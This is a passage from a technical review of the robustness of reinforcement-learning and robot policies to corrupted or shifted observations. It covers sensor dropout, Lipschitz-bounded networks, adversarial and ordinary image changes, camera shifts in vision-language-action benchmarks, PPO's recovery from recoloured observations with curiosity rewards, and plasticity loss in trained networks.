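The constant $C_{\max}$ is $L_Q L_\pi$ times the sum of the largest values the readings can take. The *mixing time* $\tau$ measures how long it takes for the starting condition of the robot and its sensors to stop affecting them. Long outages increase $\tau$, which allows larger deviations from the average.

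The average has a single factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than the squared one in the general bound, but $L_Q$ concerns the whole future return and may itself grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem also assumes that the current pattern of failures is independent of the robot's state, which cannot hold exactly if outages persist, because earlier failures have already affected the robot's actions. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues do not report $L_\pi$ or $L_Q$ for their networks, so their scores do not test how tight the bound is.

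The experiments used four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Each PPO agent trained for one million steps, with eight random seeds per design, and the team then ran the fixed policies for 100 episodes. The agents in the dropout condition had also trained with dropout, and extra inputs indicated which readings were missing. The results therefore show how well a policy can work with a fault it has trained with, but not what happens when a policy trained on complete readings first encounters that fault.

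| Design | How it uses the past | Result with all readings | Result with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | Not at all | Often the best | Largest average drop, worst on Hopper and Walker2d |
| Recurrent (GRU) | Updates a memory at every step | Competitive on HalfCheetah | Large drop, occasionally slightly above feed-forward |
| State-space (LRU, LinOSS) | Updates a memory by a linear rule | LRU competitive on HalfCheetah | Large drop, occasionally slightly above feed-forward |
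| Transformer | Looks back at a stored window of observations | Best on HalfCheetah | Highest median on all four robots |

Every design lost reward under dropout. Two more designs based on attention did poorly: Gated Transformer-XL, which also carries a memory from step to step, and UniTS, which first processes each sensor separately. The paper plots the returns but doesn't tabulate them, so readers can rank the designs but can't calculate exactly what share of its reward each one kept.

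Vogt-Lowell and colleagues attribute the Transformer's lead to attention, which lets the network weight whichever past readings were available. A recurrent network must pass everything through a memory that it updates at every step, including steps with missing readings. The explanation is plausible, but other differences may have contributed. The recurrent and state-space networks had four layers, while the Transformer had two. The Transformer also trained with some of its internal activations randomly set to zero, which may have prepared it for missing inputs.

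### Limiting the response to small changes

Another way to protect a policy is to limit how much its outputs can change when its inputs change slightly. A function is *K-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. In SortRL, the method of Nie and colleagues, $K$ is 1 and a change is measured by the largest difference in any single number. So if no input changes by more than 0.02, no action score can change by more than 0.02.

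This gives an easily checked guarantee that the policy keeps its action if each input changes by less than half the margin between the two highest action scores. Suppose the best action scores 0.9 and the next best 0.5, a margin of 0.4. A change of up to 0.2 in every input can at worst lower the first score to 0.7 and raise the second to 0.7, so the policy keeps its action under any smaller change.

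SortRL gets this property from its network. Each unit adds learned offsets to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and forms a weighted sum with fixed weights that add up to at most 1. None of these operations can enlarge a change in the input, so the whole network cannot either. Such a network is hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning, because its layers need stable averages for normalisation and the agent's observations shift as it learns. Nie and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary teacher with PPO or DQN, then trained the SortRL network to copy the teacher's actions and widen its own margins.

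The tests used *adversarial perturbations*, small changes that an attacker calculates from the network's gradients to change its decision. On training levels of the video game Jumper, PPO scored 8.69 on clean images and 3.42 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 5 of its 255 brightness levels. SortRL scored 9.10 in both cases. On new levels, PPO fell from 4.22 to 3.15, while SortRL stayed at 4.65. RADIAL-PPO, which adds a robustness penalty to ordinary PPO training, also held steady on the training levels, but its clean score was only 6.59.

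SortRL lost little reward on clean inputs in these games, but it did lose some on two simpler control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander. Nie and colleagues suggest that smoothness limits what the network can express. Smoothness suits tasks where similar observations call for similar actions. But if two observations differ by at most 0.02 in each number and need opposite actions, the two margins can add up to at most 0.04, so the network can protect both decisions only weakly.

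Training on noisy inputs has the same aim but offers no guarantee. Rodić's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, compared ordinary PPO, PPO trained with noise, PPO with a recurrent memory, and PPO with both. Rodić tested them on Cart Pole and a highway-driving simulator, with 100 episodes at each noise level. Noise training helped most, and those policies kept their clean-input performance even under heavy noise. Memory alone gave a smaller improvement, though both methods raised returns on the highway.

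Noise training can make a policy too cautious when its sensors are accurate. Suppose a robot beside a ledge trains with position errors of up to 5 centimetres. It learns to stay at least that far from the edge, since any closer reading may mean it is about to fall. With a perfect sensor it still keeps that distance and takes a longer route than necessary. Noise training also prepares the robot mainly for the errors it met in training, so a robot trained on random errors that average to zero does not learn to correct a lasting 10-centimetre offset.

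### Worst-case perturbations and ordinary image changes

Robustness to adversarial perturbations does not imply robustness to ordinary image changes. For example, a guarantee for changes of up to 5 brightness levels per pixel does not cover a camera movement that shifts the image by one pixel. If the image shows a white ball on a black background, that shift changes some pixels at the ball's edge by 255 levels.

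Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on both kinds of change. All the agents in the reported tables were *value-based*, meaning they estimate the value $Q$ of each action and take the one with the highest estimate, with no separate policy network. The study measured damage as the drop in score divided by the largest possible drop, so 0 means no loss and 1 means complete failure. Each result is an average of ten runs.

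Small, ordinary changes to the image were enough to make the trained agents fail. On Bank Heist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees caused damage of 0.997, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction caused 0.985, compared with 0.982 for a calculated adversarial perturbation. Shifting the Pong image by two pixels in one direction and one in the other made the agent lose 21 to 0, the maximum margin. The ball and paddles are still easy to locate after such a shift, so the failure comes from how the network responds to the image, not from missing information.

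Korkmaz then tested two agents trained to resist small perturbations. SA-DDQN adds a penalty when a small change to the image could make a different action look best. RADIAL calculates upper and lower limits on each action's value under such changes and penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions. The table shows the damage to each agent.

| Change | Bank Heist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
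|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Adversarial training gave almost no protection against rotation or shift. It helped against blur in some cases, and blur barely affected SA-DDQN on Bank Heist. Most of the other values are close to 1, so the table cannot show whether adversarial training made agents more fragile than ordinary training did.

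Korkmaz supports that stronger claim by varying the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 levels made an adversarially trained agent fail almost completely, but had a negligible effect on an ordinary one. Korkmaz attributes this difference to spatial frequency. Adversarial perturbations mainly add fine detail, whereas a brightness change affects the whole image evenly, so training against these perturbations may make an agent more sensitive to brightness changes. The measured spectra fit this account, but the study did not test it directly by varying the frequencies used in training. A later paper by Korkmaz, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also concludes that adversarial training limits generalisation, but it is not independent confirmation.

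The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to its effect. In the Atari tests by Nie and colleagues, an ordinary DQN agent lost every point in Pong when the attacker could change each pixel by one level. A far larger change in brightness barely affected Korkmaz's ordinary agent. Protection can also fail abruptly as attacks get stronger. SA-DQN, an agent of the same family as SA-DDQN, won Pong by 21 points at an attack strength of three levels and lost by almost 20 at five.

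The results for value-based agents may not transfer directly to PPO. A3C, a policy-gradient method, still scored 21 in Pong at one level and kept nearly all its score on Bank Heist, where DQN's score fell from 1,325.5 to 29.5. At five levels A3C also failed, and its Bank Heist score dropped from 1,109 to 115. PPO also performed worse on Jumper under adversarial perturbations, but those tests did not include rotations or shifts.

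### Camera and lighting changes for robot policies

Recent robotics research has measured larger changes on more varied tasks. The *LIBERO-Plus* benchmark (2025) alters LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. According to *DIVA* (2026), it has 10,030 variants, including 1,599 with a different camera viewpoint, 1,142 with different lighting, 1,076 with different background textures and 1,601 with image noise or degradation. Other variants reword the instruction or change the starting pose or object layout. Changes to the pose or layout alter the true state, so they are not observation transformations.

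Under the standard protocol, each policy trains only on demonstrations of the unaltered tasks, using imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The first five rows below are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The first four come from *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and the fifth from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026). The last three rows are smaller policies that Li, Blank and colleagues trained without image augmentation in *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?* (2026).

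| Policy | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| UniVLA | 1.8% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| LaST₀ | 80.2% | 86.5% | 88.8% | 77.5% |
| MCF-Proto | 69.7% | 98.3% | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 30% | 36% | 16% | 25% |
| ACT | 8% | 32% | 19% | 20% |
| Flow-matching DiT | 6% | 44% | 26% | 19% |

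The last three rows cover only the ten long tasks, with 100 variants per change and one training seed, so they are not directly comparable with the others. On the unaltered tasks, the same three policies succeeded 86, 67 and 82 percent of the time. Under camera changes, Diffusion Policy kept about 35 percent of its unaltered success rate, ACT 12 percent and the flow-matching policy 7 percent.

Camera changes did more harm than lighting changes in every row, though the gap varied from 67 percentage points for UniVLA to 6 for LaST₀ and Diffusion Policy. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another policy fine-tuned on demonstrations, which succeeded on 98.2 percent of unaltered tasks, 86.8 percent with new lighting and 60.9 percent with new camera positions. Each of the three small policies still lost about half its successes or more when the lighting changed.

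*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers a geometric explanation. A new viewpoint changes the relation between an object's position in the image and the arm movement needed to reach it. Dimmer light doesn't change that relation, so a network that still recognises the object can send the arm to the right place. MCF-Proto expresses movements in a local frame that depends on the current observation, so that similar manoeuvres get similar descriptions.

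There is also some evidence that errors accumulate. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 88.3 percent of camera variants in LIBERO's spatial tasks but only 38.7 percent in its long tasks. Task length cannot be the only reason, because the success rate was also only 38.9 percent in the object tasks. Li and colleagues compared ACT's movements with the nearest ones in the demonstrations. The typical distance rose from 0.55 on unaltered tasks to 0.71 with a changed camera, and it also rose in successful episodes.

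These policies may accumulate errors more readily than PPO policies. A PPO agent trains on the states its own actions produce, including those that follow its mistakes, so it can learn to recover. A policy trained only on successful demonstrations gets much less practice at recovery. Both can still misinterpret images from a moved camera in the same way, so the robot results are better evidence of which changes disrupt a visual policy than of how much reward PPO would lose.

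Adding new viewpoints to the training data helps a policy handle camera changes, but it can lower performance on the original camera, depending on how the viewpoints are added. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), an imitation policy trained on one camera succeeded 91.1 percent of the time on that camera and 16.8 percent of the time under camera changes. Training on a simple mixture of viewpoints raised success under camera changes to 74.7 percent but lowered success on the original camera to 78.7 percent. Training on paired views of the same states raised both, to 79.8 percent under camera changes and 93.6 percent on the original camera. Adding a training term that encouraged the same action for both views raised them further, to 87.2 percent under camera changes and 94.2 percent on the original camera.

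## Rotated and recoloured observations during training

A learning agent can in principle recover from a change that would permanently disable a fixed policy. Steinparz and colleagues tested how well PPO does this in their 2022 paper for the first Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents. PPO coped with a view rotated by 90 degrees but failed when the colours changed, although it easily learned the recoloured task from fresh weights.

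### The task and the changes

Jelly Bean World, which Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell introduced in 2020, is a grid world where green items earn +1 and red ones −1. It generates new ground as the agent moves, so an episode never has to end. A good policy moves the agent from one green item to the next while avoiding the red ones.

One experiment rotates the image by 90 degrees, and the other changes the colours of the items and the background. Each run lasts 2 million steps, with a sudden change every 500,000, so the original images return once, halfway through. Each experiment uses five random seeds.

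Steinparz and colleagues also trained baseline PPO agents on a single version of the images for the whole run. PPO solved every version easily, so the new colours must still distinguish good items from bad ones. The same runs serve as reset baselines. They report that 500,000 steps are enough for learning to converge when nothing changes. If an agent with old weights still fails after that many steps, its earlier training has held it back.

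Data collected before a change can't be the reason. PPO collected 2,048 steps per batch and made ten passes over each batch in minibatches of 64, which comes to about 244 batches and 78,000 weight updates between changes. If the agent runs in a single copy of the environment, at most one of those batches mixes old and new images.

### PPO after a rotation and after a colour swap

Rotation did little harm to PPO, which soon relearned the task and showed signs of *forward transfer*, meaning that earlier training helped later learning. Steinparz and colleagues suggest that knowledge about the items' locations carried over. A rotated view looks to the agent like a change in what its controls do, so a network that has learned to step towards green items can still recognise them and may only have to reassign its outputs.

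The colour swap was far worse, with PPO's reward collapsing and not recovering before the old colours returned. One plausible reason is that a network trained to detect green items on a white background must learn new detectors before its later layers are useful.

That explanation is incomplete because PPO recovered from the exchange of green and white alone, again with signs of forward transfer, even though that swap also recolours the whole background. PPO even recovered faster and reached a higher reward when a 90-degree rotation was added to this exchange. Both of these experiments used eight seeds. The written description of the failed experiment does not list which colour replaced which, so it is hard to know why that swap was so much harder. The results support the claim that PPO fails to recover from some colour changes, but not that it fails to recover from colour changes in general.

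### Instant recovery and forgetting

When the original colours returned, PPO's reward recovered immediately. The network must have kept its old solution through some 78,000 updates on recoloured images, or the agent would have had to learn it again. Steinparz and colleagues conclude that their experiment involved no *catastrophic forgetting*, in which later training destroys an earlier skill.

The conclusion is fair for this experiment but is weak evidence about forgetting in general, because PPO never learned the new colours. A network usually forgets an old skill when learning a new one changes the weights that the old one relies on. An agent may therefore keep its old skill simply because it learns almost nothing new. For example, if a policy gives one action a probability of 0.99, the derivative of that action's log-probability with respect to its own score is only 0.01, so choosing it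 again barely changes the weights. The agent could learn more from the other actions, but it hardly ever tries them. The paper does not report how much the weights changed, so it is unknown whether PPO was stuck in this way.

A better test of forgetting switches the observations back after the agent has mastered the new ones. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment closer to this. It creates three versions of Cart Pole by multiplying the four state readings by a different random orthogonal matrix in each, which rotates or reflects the readings and is always invertible. Three extra inputs indicate the current version. An agent trained on all three versions together learned them all, but one trained on them in sequence suffered catastrophic forgetting. The experiment used SAC-D, a discrete-action form of the soft actor-critic algorithm, so the result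 may not transfer to PPO, but it does show that an agent can forget under invertible observation changes even when it is told which version it faces.

### DQN and its store of old experience

Steinparz and colleagues ran the same experiments with DQN, a value-based agent. Unlike PPO, DQN keeps up to 1 million past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. At 50,000 steps after the first change, only 50,000 of the 550,000 stored steps, or 9 percent, contain the new observations, so a training sample of 32 steps includes about three of them. Just before the old observations return, half the steps in the buffer still date from before the change.

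Shrinking the buffer helped DQN recover quickly from rotation but helped only marginally after the colour swap. This difference makes sense if old samples do harm mainly by contradicting new ones, since rotated images resemble the old ones and recoloured images do not. The team tried buffer sizes from 1,000 to 100,000 and found that making the buffer too small hurt performance.

DQN's exploration schedule is another problem. The agent starts by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions falls to 5 percent over the first 200,000 steps, long before the first change. Nothing raises that share again when the observations change.

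The clearest evidence on both problems comes from separate experiments in which the images stayed the same but the rewards for red and green items reversed. To the agent, a sudden reversal is much like swapping red and green in the image. The reversals were either sudden or gradual and happened every 100,000 or 1 million steps. PPO adapted well to the slow, gradual reversal, got worse when the change was sudden, and struggled most with sudden reversals every 100,000 steps. DQN failed in all four settings.

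DQN recovered from sudden reversals every million steps when it had a smaller replay buffer and restarted its random exploration exactly when the rewards changed. An engineer could rarely time the restart this way, since it requires knowing when the change will happen. Neither replaying surprising samples more often nor choosing actions at random with a preference for higher-valued ones helped DQN recover. Soft Q-learning, which rewards the agent for varying its actions, did better than DQN after observation changes but worse than PPO.

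Later work supports part of this ranking. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, ran PPO and DQN on tasks whose physics or rewards changed during training, with ten seeds per task. DQN failed to adapt, while PPO had the highest average return of any method on three of the tasks. Störck and colleagues also think PPO did well because it doesn't learn from outdated experience. But PPO failed completely on a task where the agent must pick one of two boxes and the rewards flip, so discarding old data does not guarantee recovery.

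### Curiosity as a remedy

Steinparz and colleagues' remedy, *Reactive Exploration*, gives the agent an extra reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly. After a change, the agent's predictions get worse, so the extra reward rises without a separate mechanism to detect the change. The method builds on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017.

The module first compresses each observation into 128 numbers. A *forward model* predicts the next compressed observation from the current one and the action, and the size of its error becomes the curiosity reward. An *inverse model* predicts the action from two successive observations. Training it pushes the compression to keep features that the agent's actions affect and to drop random ones. Without it, a curious agent could collect endless reward by watching something unpredictable, such as a screen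 of static. Steinparz and colleagues add a third model that predicts the reward itself, for cases where the rewards change.

The agent then trains on a weighted sum:

$$r = \alpha\, r^{\text{forward}} + \beta\, r^{\text{reward}} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, r^{\text{task}}.$$

Here $r^{\text{forward}}$ is the forward model's error, $r^{\text{reward}}$ is half the squared error of the reward model, and $r^{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary reward. The colour-swap run used $\alpha = 0.85$ and $\beta = 0$, which leaves a weight of 0.15 for the task reward.

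Suppose that just after the swap the agent collects a good item, and the forward model's error is 0.04. Its reward for that step is

$$0.85 \times 0.04 + 0.15 \times 1 = 0.034 + 0.15 = 0.184.$$

If the agent steps onto an empty square and the forward model's error is the same, it gets a reward of 0.034, where plain PPO would give it nothing. An agent that has stopped collecting items therefore still earns more reward for moves that lead to unfamiliar views, where it may come across an item. Once the forward model has learned the new colours and its error has fallen to 0.01, the same step earns only 0.0085.

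The weight of 0.85 overstates curiosity's share of the total reward, because the two rewards have different scales. Steinparz and colleagues give example values of 0.01 for the curiosity reward and 0.15 for the task reward. After weighting, these become 0.0085 and 0.0225, so the task still supplies about 73 percent of the total. With equal weights, the task reward would be 15 times the curiosity reward, and the agent did no better than plain PPO. It recovered almost identically with curiosity weights of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95.

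With Reactive Exploration, PPO recovered in the recoloured periods where plain PPO had failed. It did not regain its peak before the next change, but it could given more time: in a longer run with a single colour swap after 1 million steps, it returned to its earlier level within the remaining 4 million.

Steinparz and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, an *entropy bonus*, which is a term added to PPO's objective to favour policies with more varied actions. Their plain PPO had no entropy bonus. The table compares both remedies with plain PPO and gives the p-value where the difference was significant.

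| Change | Plain PPO | Gain from curiosity reward | Gain from entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation every 500,000 steps | Small loss, then relearns | $p = 4.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | $p = 8.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Colour swap every 500,000 steps | Fails until old colours return | $p = 3.4 \times 10^{-12}$ | $p = 6.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Sudden reward reversal every 1 million steps | Gets worse | $p = 8.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | Not significant |
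| Sudden reward reversal every 100,000 steps | Struggles most | $p = 7.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | Not tested |
| Gradual reward reversal over 1 million steps | Adapts well | No clear gain | No clear gain |

Part of the apparent inability to handle new colours may therefore come from running PPO with nothing to keep it exploring. Curiosity still beat the entropy bonus on the colour swap ($p = 6.6 \times 10^{-4}$), but the two did not differ significantly on rotation. Three other curiosity methods, RND, RIDE and NovelD, performed about as well as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in runs with eight seeds.

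An agent with a curiosity reward can still react slowly to change. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) describes a test in which Plan2Explore, an agent driven by curiosity, explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a new object appeared. The agent was slow to approach the object and to learn to predict it. Changing which stored experiences it trained on made it much faster. PPO with Reactive Exploration avoids this problem because its prediction models, like its policy, train only on recent data.

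### The strength of the evidence

The p-values make the results look much more certain than they are. To compare two methods, Steinparz and colleagues averaged the reward over every 1,000 steps after the first change and kept every tenth average, which gives 150 values for a curve covering the remaining 1.5 million steps. They applied the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether values from one group tend to be higher than those from the other. The test assumes that the values are independent, but neighbouring values are only 10,000 steps apart, about five PPO batches, and an agent that is stuck at one will probably still be stuck at the next.

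Only the separate runs are independent, and five runs per method can't produce such small p-values. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so even if every run of one method beat every run of the other, the two-sided p-value would be 2/252, or about 0.008. That would be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the improvement on the colour swap may well be real. But the paper shows the gains only as curves and doesn't give scores for individual runs, so a reader can't calculate how large or consistent the gains are.

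The comparison also slightly favours the remedy, because the team chose the curiosity weight after measuring the sizes of the two rewards in a preliminary run on their own task, while plain PPO used the default settings of the Stable-Baselines3 library. This matters less because results were similar for weights from 0.85 to 0.95.

A larger limitation is that the task and the network are small. The image has 121 pixels, there are two kinds of item, and the network has two convolutional layers and one further layer before its outputs. An agent that moves at random soon reaches an item worth collecting, which may be why the entropy bonus helped so much. On a task where reward follows only a long sequence of correct actions, random actions would rarely earn it, and curiosity might lead the agent to explore things unrelated to the task.

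The Cart Pole experiment with the reversed motor provides some support from a second environment. Plain PPO failed to recover, but PPO with Reactive Exploration did, this time with weights of 0.15 for each prediction error and 0.7 for the task. The experiment also altered the pole and the cart, so it is only indirect evidence about altered observations.

The team tested gradual changes to the rewards and to the strength of Cart Pole's motor, but not gradual rotation or colour change. PPO succeeded when the rewards reversed slowly, but this result may not carry over to a slow change of colour, because the images stay familiar when only the rewards change.

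### Replications and later experiments

No independent replication of the rotation or colour-swap results appears to have been published by October 2026. One obstacle may be Jelly Bean World, which Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Forager* runs slowly and uses more memory the further the agent explores. They knew of only two papers that had used Jelly Bean World, and the paper by Steinparz and colleagues was not one of them.

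Tang and colleagues built Forager, a faster grid world based on similar principles, and found that PPO with a recurrent memory coped well with continual learning in it. In the earlier study, adding a memory made PPO learn more slowly, and the agent often learned to avoid all items when rewards changed gradually or frequently. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier task needs no memory, whereas Forager's tasks reward an agent for remembering what lies outside its view.

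The closest later experiment shifts the view instead of turning or recolouring it. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach a goal in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 of 400 episodes, they moved everything in the agent's view by one cell along both axes, and cells that left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. The change is invertible and keeps most neighbouring cells together. PPO's success rate dipped slightly, then recovered to nearly that of an agent whose view had not changed.

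DQN and A2C, another policy-gradient method, dropped sharply and only partly recovered. DQN's average success rate over all 400 episodes was 0.479, compared with 0.687 without the shift. Because the first 250 episodes were the same, the gap in success rate over the last 150 must have averaged about 0.55. A2C, like PPO, discards its old data, so the absence of a replay buffer can't be the whole reason PPO recovered quickly. With only five runs per method, the ranking of the three is uncertain. Wibowo and colleagues also reviewed selected earlier studies on changing conditions and found none that tested a change in the observation function.

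*Learning to Undo* (2026) does use rotation and colour, but for transfer between separate source and target tasks. Its targets include simulated robots whose velocity readings are rotated by 45 degrees, and Atari games that switch from greyscale to colour. The switch to a new task is explicit for the agent in that setting, whereas PPO in Jelly Bean World had to detect the change from its falling reward.

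## Why a trained network is slow to relearn

PPO failed to learn the recoloured images of Jelly Bean World because of something it carried over from its earlier training. Researchers have proposed four main causes of such failures: units that no longer respond, features that have become too alike, an optimiser adjusted to the old gradients, and a policy that no longer tries enough different actions. Most of the experiments behind these proposals change something other than the observations, or change nothing, so they are indirect evidence about observation drift.

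### Plasticity loss, forgetting and collapse

Plasticity loss is a network's reduced ability to learn something new. The direct way to measure it is to give a trained network and a fresh one the same new problem. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, did this with an image classifier that learned 100 kinds of object, five at a time. Earlier training helped at first, and the classifier beat a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

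The kind of plasticity loss discussed here differs from both *forgetting* and *overfitting*. In the colour-swap experiment, PPO failed to learn a new skill but didn't forget its old one. An overfitted network does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones, whereas a network with this kind of plasticity loss can't even fit the new training data well.

*Policy collapse* is a lasting fall in reward after an agent has learned a good policy, and it can occur even in an unchanging environment. Dohare and colleagues used PPO to train an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot, the MuJoCo Ant, walk on a floor with constant friction. The agent's reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. They attribute this to both forgetting and plasticity loss, because the agent lost a good policy and then could not relearn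 one.

The usual test of plasticity loss in PPO is *Slippery Ant*, in which the floor's friction changes every 2 million steps to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00. In 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. The observation function stays the same throughout, so the test measures how PPO copes with new physics, not with transformed observations. Part of the decline may not come from the friction changes, because PPO also collapses when the friction stays constant.

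Another experiment by Dohare and colleagues does transform the inputs, though it uses supervised learning. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and it trained on each of 60,000 images once before the pixels switched to a new fixed shuffle, for up to 800 shuffles. The network was not convolutional, so reordering its first-layer weights would have undone each shuffle. Accuracy rose over the first few shuffles and then fell steadily, even though every shuffle was equally hard to learn.

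### Dead units and large weights

Most of these networks use *ReLU* units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the sum is negative for every training example, the unit is dead. The gradient for its incoming weights is then zero, so training on those examples can't revive it. In the shuffled-digit experiment, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks, while the average size of the weights kept growing.

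An observation transformation can deactivate units or make dead ones active again. Suppose a unit subtracts 0.5 from a reading and outputs the result if it is positive. The unit is dead while readings stay between −0.2 and 0.2. If a fault multiplies the readings by 4, they can reach 0.8, and any above 0.5 will activate the unit. An offset can also silence a unit that was useful. The number of dead units before a change therefore does not reliably predict how many units the agent can use afterwards.

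Large weights slow relearning because each update moves a weight only a limited distance. With the Adam optimiser, that distance is usually no more than about the learning rate. In an earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) use this to argue that units with small incoming weights adapt faster. For example, if a sensor's sign reverses, the weight on it may have to reverse too. At a learning rate of 0.001, going from 0.05 to −0.05 takes at least 100 updates of that size, while going from 2 to −2 takes at least 4,000.

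Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces little-used units during training. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over time, so a dead unit scores zero. The method replaces a tiny fraction of units per update, choosing those with the lowest scores. It gives them fresh random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that replacement does not disturb what the network already does. New units are exempt from replacement for a set number of updates. In the Ant experiments, the method replaced about one of the 256 units in each layer every 39 updates.

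In Slippery Ant, PPO with continual backpropagation showed little or no plasticity loss. But the agent also used *L2 regularisation*, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, because its performance was otherwise too sensitive to the settings. L2 regularisation alone also largely prevented the decline, but the penalty had to be ten times as strong, which kept the agent from finding better policies. On Walker, another simulated robot, performance still declined somewhat with L2 regularisation alone but not with both methods.

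These interventions are better evidence than the rise in dead units alone, but they do not show that dead units are the main cause. In the shuffled-digit experiment, L2 regularisation reduced plasticity loss even though it increased the share of dead units. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse but left dead units and weight size about the same as ordinary training did, so at least one cause must be something other than dead units or weight size.

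### Feature rank and the failure of clipping

A network can lose useful features even if many of its units remain active. If two units always rise and fall together, the second adds no information. *Feature rank* measures how many independent directions the last hidden layer uses, for example the smallest number that accounts for 99 percent of the variation in its outputs. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) tracked this measure in PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds per setting and no change to the environment. The policy network's rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot experiments, two for each robot, using different types of unit.

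Moalla and colleagues also tested for what they call *capacity loss*. They took copies of the agent's network at different points in training and trained each copy, for a fixed number of updates, to imitate a randomly initialised network. Copies from later in training did worse, and in the policy network the error rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed. Because every copy learned from fixed data, poor exploration during this test can't explain the result.

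Low rank also weakens PPO's clipping, because updates for one situation then change the policy more in others. Suppose a network has one working feature $f$, with value 1 in situation $x$ and 2 in situation $y$. The agent pushes right with probability $\sigma(wf)$, where $w$ starts at 0, so both probabilities start at 0.5. If pushing right has a positive advantage in both situations and the clip range is 0.2, each sample should stop raising its own probability at 0.6.

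The probability in $y$ reaches 0.6 when $w$ is about 0.20, and the sample from $y$ then has no gradient. The probability in $x$ is only 0.55 at that point, so the sample from $x$ keeps raising $w$ until it reaches about 0.41. By then the probability in $y$ is 0.69, which gives a ratio of 1.38, above the clip limit of 1.2. With richer features, $x$ and $y$ could depend on largely different weights, and an update for one would barely affect the other. Moalla and colleagues found the same pattern in their Atari runs, where ratios went furthest beyond the clip limit when the rank was very low.

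Once nearly every unit in the last hidden layer has died, the policy gives the same near-uniform action probabilities in every situation. Reward collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four robots. Making more passes over each batch caused the collapse to come sooner, but this intervention does not isolate the effect of rank, because extra passes affect much more than rank.

*Proximal Feature Optimization* (PFO), the remedy Moalla and colleagues propose, extends PPO's idea of staying close to the old policy from the action probabilities to the features. It adds a penalty

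$$L^{\text{PFO}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\lVert \phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t) \rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ contains the sums inside the units of the last hidden layer, before the ReLU step. If one sum moves from 1.0 to 1.3 and another from −0.5 to −0.9, the penalty is $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$. A penalty on the units' outputs would miss the second change, because that unit outputs 0 both times, although it has moved further from becoming active again.

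With PFO, the networks had fewer dead units, a higher rank and less capacity loss, and their ratios exceeded the clip limits by less. PPO no longer collapsed on the games Phoenix and NameThisGame. Since PFO changed all of these at once, the result supports the account as a whole but doesn't show that rank in particular was the cause.

A second intervention, in which the policy and the critic shared all layers but the last, suggests that moderately low rank is not harmful in itself. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, the rank settled at low values, yet the agents avoided collapse. On Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing made the rank and the reward collapse completely. Sharing also became harmful on Phoenix when 90 percent of the rewards were hidden. An agent that stops earning reward after an observation change might face a similar problem if its policy and critic share layers, but Moalla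 and colleagues did not test such changes.

### An optimiser adjusted to old gradients

Adam, the optimiser that PPO programs usually use, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2.$$

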